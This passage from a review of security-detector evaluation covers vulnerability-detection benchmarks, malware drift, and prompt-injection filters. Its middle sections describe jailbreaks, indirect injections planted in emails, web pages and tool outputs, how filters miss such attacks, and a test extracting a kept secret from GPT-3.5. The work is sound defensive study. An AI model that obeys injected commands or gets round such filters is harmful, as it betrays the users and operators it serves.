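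A cut-off function may still contain its flaw, so these percentages do not measure how often the models had to guess. Most recent models accept far longer inputs, but even a complete function may not be enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow that divides by one of the values it receives. The program crashes if that value is zero, but telling whether it ever is requires seeing the rest of the program. Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours on the 300 functions they had drawn from the three collections. They confirmed 151 as vulnerable, and in every case the decision required code or conditions outside the function. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could invent a context in which the function would be vulnerable.

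Yet 88% of the 81 research papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed test models on single functions. To see how a model could score well on this task, they trained a simple classifier that only counted words. On BigVul, its F1 was 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published method. On Devign, it was 0.62 against 0.68, but that comparison means little because almost half of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable, so flagging every function would give about 0.65. On DiverseVul, the classifier scored only 0.11 against 0.48, so the best published method must have learned more than word counts on that dataset.

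Risse and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that such detectors can identify vulnerable functions. This goes a little too far as a criticism of the task itself. A function that fails to check its inputs is riskier than one that checks them, even if nobody can be certain whether either is vulnerable, so a tool that ranks functions by risk could still save reviewers time. The criticism of the scores is stronger, because an F1 of 0.96 on questions that experts cannot answer from the same information almost certainly comes from clues in the dataset.

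### Benchmarks in a language model's training text

Evertz and colleagues trained the model for ten rounds on data that included the leaked functions and their labels. A language model that once read the same code on the internet may remember much less. *OpenAnt* (2026) names the public Juliet and OWASP test collections as probable training material. Researchers have tested in several ways whether having read them actually helps a model.

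One way to check is to ask the model to complete a text it may have memorised. In the probe mentioned earlier, Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 developers' notes from PrimeVul. They found no memorised text, though they would have counted even a 75% overlap in words as a match. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tests for memorised answers instead. The researchers gave three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, only the file names of OWASP test cases and asked which were vulnerable. The models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Neither test can rule out leakage, since a model might recognise a piece of code and recall its label without being able to recite the code or connect the label with a file name.

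Comparing older and newer test items avoids this problem. *JavaVulBench* (2026) automates the comparison for Java code by dividing its test set into vulnerabilities published before and after each model's training data ends. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) split 417 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Linux kernel code into those from before and after the start of 2025, and found that models did no measurably better on the older pairs. But the best score was only 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%, and several of the models were small, with as few as 4 billion parameters. The result is therefore little evidence about whether memory helps a model that does well.

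*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examined the explanations that five leading models gave for their verdicts, and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors between vulnerabilities from before and after the models' training. *Sifting the Noise* also tested newer code, from five projects with flaws that appeared 10 to 12 months after training ended. An agent that checked a conventional code scanner's warnings on this code had an F1 of 95.5%. This score is not comparable with the 52.1% on kernel code, because judging a specific warning is a different task from finding a flaw unaided, but it shows that a high score is possible without memorised answers.

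This check is becoming harder to use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the training data of some current models runs to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer test items, and that several Chinese developers state no end date. The review also cites evidence that models may have seen SWE-bench Verified, a popular bug-fixing test, in training. Given only a bug's description, models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for other projects. Differences between the projects may explain part of this gap, but it is still a reason to distrust scores on old public tests.

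### Evidence from newly found flaws

A flaw that nobody knew about cannot be in the training data as a labelled answer. In *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected evidence of language models finding such flaws in real software. They counted a capability only if most of the results held up, normally as judged by the software's maintainers, its vendor or an independent reviewer. By October 2025, agents based on language models had found, confirmed and fixed real vulnerabilities without human help.

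In 2024, GPT-4 did no better than guessing on PrimeVul's pairs, and Ding and colleagues concluded that useful detection was a long way off. Within two years, agents that could search whole programs and prove a flaw by triggering it were finding real flaws. Real discoveries also avoid the problems with missing context and labels, because the agent has the surrounding code and a maintainer has a reason to reject a false report.

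But they measure precision, not the detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws an agent missed. Published successes can also give too favourable a picture. Many come from the companies that built the systems, while maintainers have received large numbers of invalid reports from other users of AI. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. This fits the new abilities but does not show how reliable any one product is.

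A buyer can estimate part of an agent's detection rate by running it on an older version of a program and counting how many flaws it finds out of those that other people later reported. The reports must date from after the model's training data ends, and the agent must have no internet access, or it could look up the answers. The count would still leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

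## Holding out whole sources: filters for malicious prompts

Even a test set with no copies of training examples can contain the same shortcuts as the training data if both come from the same collection. The held-out-source test is a stricter check that keeps a whole collection out of training and uses it for testing. This test is well suited to filters for malicious prompts, because the data usually used for them makes shortcuts easy to learn.

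A filter for malicious prompts checks text before it reaches a language model and flags attempts to misuse or hijack the model. Some users ask directly for something harmful. Others try a jailbreak, which puts the request inside a story or a role to get around the model's safety training. A prompt injection is text containing commands meant to override the model's instructions. It is indirect if a third party planted the commands in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

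No public collection covers all of this, so developers combine many. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for testing, leaving 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones and six contain both. The harmless prompts include emails from the energy company Enron, and the malicious ones include emails from a prompt-injection contest. A filter can therefore label an Enron email correctly just by recognising its source. Given the dataset sizes, a program that recognised only which dataset a prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right for about 90% of the prompts.

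### Setting aside one dataset at a time

When Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, processes a prompt, each layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each of Fomin's classifiers is a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each activation by a weight and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin fitted it to the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. It adds little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway, but it needs access to the model's internals.

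The test has four steps:

1. Set one dataset aside and train a probe on the other 16.
2. Score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
3. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn.
4. Pool the scores and calculate the AUC. Pooling is necessary because a dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
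| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For Llama, the chance that a malicious prompt scores lower than a harmless one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The pooled AUC may be somewhat too low because it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and one probe may score everything higher than another. It may also be slightly too high because Fomin chose which layer to read partly by held-out accuracy.

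Results for individual datasets vary much more than the average. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which plants commands in the output of an agent's tools, but only 43% of the plainly harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. On one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the rest of that dataset was in the training data and 69.1% when it was not. On another, the two figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The cross-validation score can't be used to predict whether accuracy on a new source will drop a lot or a little.

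Single-class datasets make the shortcut easy, but they do not explain the whole gap. Fomin also looked at the mixed datasets alone, excluding one that is 95% malicious. On the remaining five, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower in the held-out test than in cross-validation.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found even larger drops. Their probes, each trained on one harmless and one malicious collection, were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of prompts from two malicious collections they weren't trained on. With the same Llama model that Fomin used, their probes caught 15% or 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, depending on the training data, while Fomin's caught 91%. Training on 16 datasets instead of two probably helped Fomin's probe, though the set-ups also differ in other ways.

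Wang and colleagues also tested what their probes had learned by having a language model replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the language model also rephrased the requests from two of the collections, the probes flagged at most 17%. Much of what the probes had learned was therefore how these collections phrase requests.

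### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features hold up across datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Fomin then trained a probe on these features and calculated the retention of each:

rⱼ = minimum over i of ( wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ )

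Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and the numerator is its weight after retraining without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0. Removing one dataset cuts the weight to 0.06, while removing any other leaves it above 1.8. The feature's retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03, because retention is the lowest ratio across all the datasets. Fomin found a similar feature that kept only 3% of its weight when one particular dataset was removed. It was far more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made it look trustworthy.

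Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend on the chosen cut-off. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

A feature can also have low retention because it is a genuine sign of a kind of attack that only one dataset contains, so it loses its weight when that dataset is held out. The dataset that accounts for the most shortcuts, six, consists of attempts to extract a password, and only one other dataset, a very small one, covers the same task. Some of those six features may therefore be genuine signs of password extraction.

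A second classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The features therefore contain almost all the information a probe would need to use the dataset as a shortcut, but this does not prove that the probe does so. Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features carried the same information, as other header bytes did in the VPN detector. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

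### Remedies that barely helped

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe so that a second classifier cannot tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
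| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Give every category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the second remedy's loss of 1.75 points came from the particular directions it removed. Accuracy rose by 21 points on the contest emails but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. A command inside a tool's output is typical of InjecAgent but is also a real sign of an attack, so removing everything typical of a dataset will sometimes remove evidence of attacks. Fomin did not search all possible settings, and a better-tuned version of one of these remedies might work better.

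David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by changing the language model's input. They followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On held-out datasets, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, whose scores were already high. They do not claim to have closed the gap. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking it to choose between malicious and harmless. David and Fomin scored each dataset's attacks against one fixed set of harmless prompts, which makes the datasets easier to compare.

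### False alarms on unfamiliar subjects and formats

Most of the figures so far concern missed attacks, but *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) concentrated on harmless prompts. Shire and Kim trained three filters on a mixed collection of 27,000 prompts. The best, based on the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. They then collected 872 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar subjects from three public collections, and the same filter flagged 31% of them. Another filter, which only counts words and word pairs, gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help making a legal research tool resist hijacking.

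A different threshold would not have solved this. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while holding false alarms on these prompts to 10% or less. At best, the DeBERTa filter still flagged about 23% of them. It gave many harmless security prompts scores above 0.9, well within the range of scores for real attacks.

Adding suitable training examples seemed to help. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts about security and retrained two of the filters. They also wrote a second test set of 600 harmless prompts.

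| Harmless test prompts | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

If Shire and Kim had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have seemed solved. The added examples resembled those prompts, so the filters learned to recognise the researchers' style of harmless prompt. Using more or fewer of the 419 examples made no clear difference to results on the public prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether examples from the public collections would work better.

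The source also mattered among the public prompts. The DeBERTa filter flagged 37% of those from LMSYS, a collection absent from its training data, but 18% and 5% of those from two collections that had also supplied training prompts. Phrasing explains part of this difference, because prompts written as orders or role-play caused more false alarms from every source. After allowing for that, Shire and Kim still found a smaller effect of the source. The difference may also arise because a language model had rewritten the harmless training prompts, while the LMSYS prompts kept their original wording.

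Changes of subject caused false alarms in one filter and missed attacks in another. The word-counting filter flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but no harmless medical ones, and still caught 97% of the attacks written in legal language. DistilBERT rarely flagged harmless computer code but caught only 44% of the attacks phrased for a coding setting, compared with at least 99% in medicine, law and finance. F1 alone would not show whether a filter had raised false alarms or missed attacks.

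Formatting also had a large effect, roughly doubling the DeBERTa filter's false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from their security sets and changed only the packaging. The filter had flagged 38% of the security prompts in their original form. It flagged 72% when they were wrapped in JSON, a common data format, 80% when they were padded with other text, and 92% when they followed a line that looked like a system instruction, though that line may also have changed the meaning of some prompts. These percentages don't predict the false-alarm rate in ordinary use, because Shire and Kim chose the prompts for their difficulty, and all are single messages in English.

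### Scores that look like probabilities

Many filters give a score between 0 and 1, which users easily take for the probability of an attack. That is correct only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the inputs with scores near 0.2 are attacks, and so on for other scores. To measure this, researchers sort the inputs into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

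calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − a_b|

In each bin b, n_b is the number of inputs, s_b is their average score and a_b is the share that are attacks. N is the total number of inputs. A value near 0 is supposed to mean that users can trust the scores.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) applied this measure to Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, on 838 emails and tables, some with planted scams or misinformation. The filter's error was 0.062. Only 60 of the documents contained an attack, so a useless filter that gave every document a score of 0 would have an error of 60/838, or 0.072, which is only slightly worse. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, the same useless filter would have an error of 0.001.

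Biswas therefore repeated the calculation for the attacks alone and got 0.907. This number is 1 minus the average score of the attacks. It is not a calibration error in the usual sense, because even a perfectly calibrated filter would do badly on it if attacks were hard to tell from harmless text. But it does show that the attacks scored only 0.093 on average. At most 19% of them can have scored 0.5 or more, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least four in five.

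A lower threshold chosen in advance did not work well on other data either. For each of three filters, Biswas set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection raised an alarm. That collection had 399 harmless prompts, so the threshold depended on about four of them. At the same thresholds, the filters flagged 13% to 46% of the harmless prompts in another collection, which uses words typical of attacks to provoke false alarms. In a less extreme test, on harmless emails and tables, they flagged 3% to 40%.

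Biswas's main finding is that the filters scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, with an average score below 0.01. The low thresholds partly force this result. If the threshold is 0.004, an attack counts as missed only when it scores below 0.004. Biswas acknowledges this but adds that most missed attacks scored well below the threshold.

A new threshold can repair a filter only if its scores still tend to rank attacks above harmless inputs. Biswas also asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each input contained an injection, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. On documents with planted commands to change the form of the answer, such as its language, the model missed 81% of the attacks at the old threshold. But its AUC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, which left plenty of room to lower the threshold. The three dedicated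 filters had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.63 on the same documents, so no threshold could separate attacks from harmless documents well. The AUC from even a small labelled sample of new inputs can therefore help a buyer decide whether to adjust a filter or replace it.

### The version behind the name

When a general language model does the filtering, the result also depends on the model's version. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4, so they ran the same instructions on three versions from OpenAI.

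| Version | Detection rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82% | 87% | 89% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41% | 96% | 77% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 62% | 88% | 82% |

These percentages fit a test of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful, so chance cannot explain the differences. The second version missed 92 hateful tweets, compared with 28 for the first, but its false alarms fell from 19 to 3. It may have been just as good at interpreting the tweets but applied a narrower definition of hate. Evertz and colleagues think better instructions could probably correct this, but someone would first have to notice the change.

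They call all three versions GPT-4 snapshots, which is a little loose, since they list the second under GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere and the third belongs to GPT-4.1. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong when a paper gives only a general name, but provides less evidence about updates that a vendor makes without telling customers. They also compared two versions of a single product, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by telling the model to keep a secret and then trying to extract it. One version revealed the secret in 4.6% of 1,000 attempts and the other in 16.1%.

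The wording of the instructions can matter even more than the model version. Fomin gave Llama four instructions for spotting indirect injections. Detection ranged from 11% with 1.4% false alarms to 93% with 18.9% false alarms. A test report for such a filter needs to include the exact model version and the full instructions, and the buyer has to use both unchanged.

### What public datasets leave out

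A held-out dataset may still closely resemble the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests. The probe caught 71% of their requests overall when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 45% when Fomin held out the whole category. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All of these were harmless, so a probe could be tested on supposedly unseen harmless prompts that it had trained on.

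Public datasets can also differ in form from the text a filter receives in use. A filter that protects an agent mostly receives records, lists and short confirmations from software tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released filters on tool outputs like these from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first ran these calls without any language model or attack, so all the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the data, ran the calls again and labelled every output that had changed as malicious.

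The table shows how five of the filters performed on BIPIA, a public benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted commands. The detection rates use thresholds that give a 1% false alarm rate on each test. The last column uses each filter's default threshold.

| Filter | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | False alarms, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
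| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |

The filters' order changed along with their scores, whereas the order of models hardly changed when scores fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent environments. Rankings by false alarms were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the agent environments. But false alarm rates on ordinary text were a poor guide to those on agents' outputs. One filter flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs, and PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a new password.

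PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data includes 1,116 inputs from that benchmark. The data also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs with those attacks and 56% of the outputs with the other nine, so training on the text of an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best in both agent environments, was trained on commands planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu found none of the test attacks in the parts of its training data that could be checked.

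A buyer who cannot retrain a filter needs to find a source that the vendor did not use to run a held-out-source test. Only two of the 15 filters came with enough information to check whether the vendor had used a given source. Liu's figures also have limits, because the tool outputs were simulated and real ones are messier. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which favours the filters.

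The studies also disagree about what a filter should catch. Many of BIPIA's planted commands ask for something harmless, such as a book recommendation. Biswas left these out, arguing that a filter may be right to give them a low score. Liu counted commands for unrelated harmless tasks as attacks, and every approach except PIGuard caught at most 39% of them. Liu's definition makes more sense for an agent that should take orders only from its user, because any command from a third party is unwanted. A low detection rate on such commands would not count against a filter meant only to stop harmful content.

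## Testing on later data: malware that changes

A malware detector has to label files written after its training. Developers can imitate this by training the detector on older files and testing it on newer ones. Many malware researchers instead use cross-validation, which puts files from all periods in both the training and the test data.

Splitting data at random into training and test sets overstates how well malware detectors work. Malware comes in families whose members share much of their code, so a detector trained on one member will probably recognise the others. In ten-fold cross-validation, both members of a family of two land in the same fold only about one time in ten, and all members of a family of five only about one time in 10,000, so nearly every test file from a family has a relative in the training data. In real use, new families keep appearing. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain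 and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Of the 635 malware families they found in the apps from 2019, 259 (41%) had not appeared in any earlier year of the collection.

### Three rules and a summary score

The best-known rules for testing in time order come from *TESSERACT*. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published the original version in 2019, with 129,728 Android apps, and Kan and colleagues later extended it to 259,230. There are three rules:

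1. Training comes before testing. For every training item a and every test item b, time(a) < time(b). Otherwise the detector learns from the future.
2. Both classes come from the same period. The tester divides the test data into slots, such as months. In a slot that starts at t and lasts Δ, every item b, malicious or harmless, must satisfy t ≤ time(b) < t + Δ.
3. The test has a realistic share of malware. If δ is the share in the test and σ is the estimated share in the wild, then δ ≈ σ. Kan and colleagues use 10% for Android apps.

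The third rule matters because precision, and therefore F1, rises with the share of malware in the test data. The rule does not apply to the training data, where developers may choose whatever share works best.

A test in time order produces a series of scores, one for each slot. To compare detectors, Kan and colleagues reduce the series to one number, the area under time (AUT):

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (F_k + F_{k+1}) / 2

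Here N is the number of slots, F_k is the F1 in slot k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose a detector's monthly F1 scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, so the AUT is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. A detector that scored 0.625 every month would have the same AUT, but its F1 in the fifth month would be more than twice as high. A buyer should therefore ask for the monthly scores as well.

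### Two detectors over four years

Kan and colleagues applied the rules to DREBIN and to DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. They used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

| How the data was split | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test includes apps older than the training data | 0.64 | 0.62 |
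| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the last row follows all three rules. Its 0.36 for DeepDrebin is probably too low, because the errors Kan and colleagues count for the same four years give an F1 of about 0.45. DeepDrebin's AUT over the 48 months was 0.49, almost the same as DREBIN's 0.50.

Most of the loss came from missed malware. In four years, DREBIN missed 13,251 malicious apps, roughly two in three, and raised 3,201 false alarms. Its AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two.

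Part of the gap between the first and last rows may come from the amount of training data rather than its age. The detectors trained on about 233,000 apps in cross-validation, but on only about 58,000 when the training data came from 2014 alone. Training on 58,000 apps drawn from all five years would have separated the effect of age from the effect of quantity.

In the third row, mismatched periods lowered DREBIN's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30. In the 2019 version, the same mistake had raised it from 0.58 to 0.77. Both can happen because a detector may learn to recognise the period instead of the malware. Suppose the harmless training apps date from 2014 and the malicious ones from 2016, when many apps call a system function that did not exist in 2014. The detector may learn to treat that function as a sign of malware. If the harmless test apps are also too old to use the function, the detector correctly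 passes them and the score rises. If the harmless test apps date from 2017, many of them call the function, so the detector wrongly flags them and the score falls.

### Newer apps

These apps are at least eight years old, and DREBIN dates from 2014. Haque and colleagues ran a similar test on newer apps. They trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a first test. The table gives the first-test results for their best detector, which is based on decision trees.

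| Test apps | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 98.3% | 2.7% | 0.975 |
| 2016–2017 | 49.5% | 1.9% | 0.595 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.9% | 1.3% | 0.472 |

The first row slightly overstates the detector's performance, because the detector had trained on apps from 2014 before labelling those from December 2013. The F1 in the last row is also misleading. Haque and colleagues wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, against more than 44,000 harmless ones in each year. At a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, a detector would raise about 580 false alarms on the harmless apps from 2025, so its F1 would be 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious apps. The detection rate is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the share of malware, but the average gives the 23 malicious apps from 2025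 as much weight as the 41,585 from 2019.

F1 dropped sharply in 2017 and was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, so performance did not fall steadily. Some of these swings may come from how the apps were collected, since AndroZoo takes them from many stores and a change in the mix of stores would look like drift.

In practice, a detector from 2014 would be updated before 2025, so it is more useful to know how well detectors keep working with regular updates. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, updating each detector every month with 50 to 400 newly labelled apps. Every detector's F1 score still trended downwards over 30 months, whatever the number of labels.

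When Herzog and colleagues tested some of the detectors on older collections, the decline was mild on one and absent on two. One of those two, APIGraph, takes its harmless apps from Google Play and its malware mostly from another source. A detector can exploit such a difference for years, as in the two-store experiment, so the detectors may have held up on APIGraph by recognizing where apps came from, which would hide the effect of changes in the malware.

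Drift also seems milder in some other kinds of malware. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard detector's F1 on Windows programs fell from 0.948 for files from mid-2023 to 0.905 for files from the second half of 2024. Kan and colleagues report an AUT of 0.97 for malicious PDF files, but over only ten weeks in 2012. On Windows files from 2017 and 2018, they saw a clear drop in January 2018. The dataset's creators had deliberately included harder malware from 2018, which explains part of the drop.

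Lorenzo Cavallaro worked on both versions of *TESSERACT*, Herzog's study and Chow's study, so these are not independent of one another. *LAMDA* comes from a separate team and also found large losses in performance.

### Returning malware and the choice of date

Testing in time order requires a date for every app, and an app can have several. Kan and colleagues used the date on which someone last changed the app's code file. Attackers can easily fake this date, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Chow and colleagues point out that criminals also republish old malware, so users may encounter an app years after its code date. Industry partners confirmed to them that old malware still circulates.

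To test the effect, Chow and colleagues drew six samples of apps with code dates from 2014 to 2018, three from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and three from AndroZoo as it stood in 2025. Among apps dated 2017 and 2018, the 2025 samples contained more malware from already known families. The same sampling rules therefore produced a different, probably easier, test six years later.

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists recurring drift, in which old patterns return, alongside sudden, gradual and incremental drift. If a store's new uploads include a lot of old malware, a detector may do better there than a test by code date predicts. Recurring drift also means developers can't safely drop old examples from the training data.

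Chow and colleagues recommend dating an app by when the store published it, since that is when users could first install it. The date it was first submitted to VirusTotal is a poor substitute. For 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023, they compared the two dates month by month using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical. The yearly averages were between 0.13 and 0.23.

### Lucky years and small samples

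A test can follow all three rules and still give a lucky result. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on apps from one year of the 259,230-app dataset and tested them on apps from the next. The table gives the AUT for each pair of years.

| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
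| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MALSCAN | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

A researcher who tested only on data from 2018 would have ranked MALSCAN first. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test over several periods and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

They also asked how many apps a test needs. They drew samples in three ways from Google Play apps published between 2021 and 2023, then tested five detectors on them. The last column gives the lowest and highest average F1 over time.

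| Sampling method | Malicious apps | Harmless apps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample of all apps | 206 | 26,741 | 0.01–0.11 |
| A separate random sample of each class | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.55–0.61 |
| The same, with nine harmless apps for each malicious one | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.27–0.46 |

The first method leaves fewer than six malicious apps a month, too few to train or measure a detector. The second method breaks the third rule, because 42% of the apps are malicious. Chow and colleagues recommend the third method, under which detectors score much lower than the 0.70 or more that the best ones reached on the older apps. Some of the difference must come from stricter data, since all the apps are from one store and two antivirus detections were enough for an app to count as malware.

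The third method's figure of 10% malware may also be far too high for a realistic test for Google Play, because only 0.8% of the apps in the first method's random sample were malicious. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that 10% may be out of date and say they kept it for lack of a better source.

### What updates gain and what they cost

Developers can slow the decline by retraining a detector on new, labelled files. Labelling every file is expensive, so many use active learning. Each month, experts label only the files that the detector classified with the least confidence, and the developers add them to the training data. *Trident* (2026) describes this as the predominant answer to drift, effective but costly.

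Another remedy is rejection, in which the detector sets aside files that look unfamiliar for a person to check. Kan and colleagues compared these remedies over the 48 months. For rejection, they used Transcendent, which Barbero and colleagues had developed.

| Remedy | Apps to label or check by hand | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
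| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Retraining on all new apps | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection | 29,391 (DREBIN), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling the first 1% of apps, about 42 a month, gave nearly half of the gain from labelling everything. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 1,993 apps take 25 working days and 201,490 take about ten years. Even 1% can be a lot for a company that sees most new malware. *CITADEL* (2025) puts the number of new malicious Android apps at nearly 300,000 a month. Labelling 1% of those would mean nearly 3,000 apps, almost twice what the average company could label in a month.

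Rejection seems less worthwhile than active learning. For DREBIN, it created about fifteen times as much manual work as 1% active learning and improved performance much less. The AUT for rejection also leaves out the rejected apps, which are likely to be the difficult ones. A company that checks these apps anyway could add them to the training data and get some of the benefit of active learning.

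Rejection works only if a detector is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. Herzog and colleagues let their detectors reject as many apps each month as people labelled, and F1 on the remaining apps fell for most detectors. CADE assumes that mistakes lie far from the training data, but its mistakes were concentrated among apps that resembled that data. All four versions of Transcendent improved, as in Kan's experiment. CADE had an F1 of 0.89 and 1% false alarms on APIGraph, but an F1 of 0.44 and 17% false alarms when Haque and colleagues ran it on their own collection.

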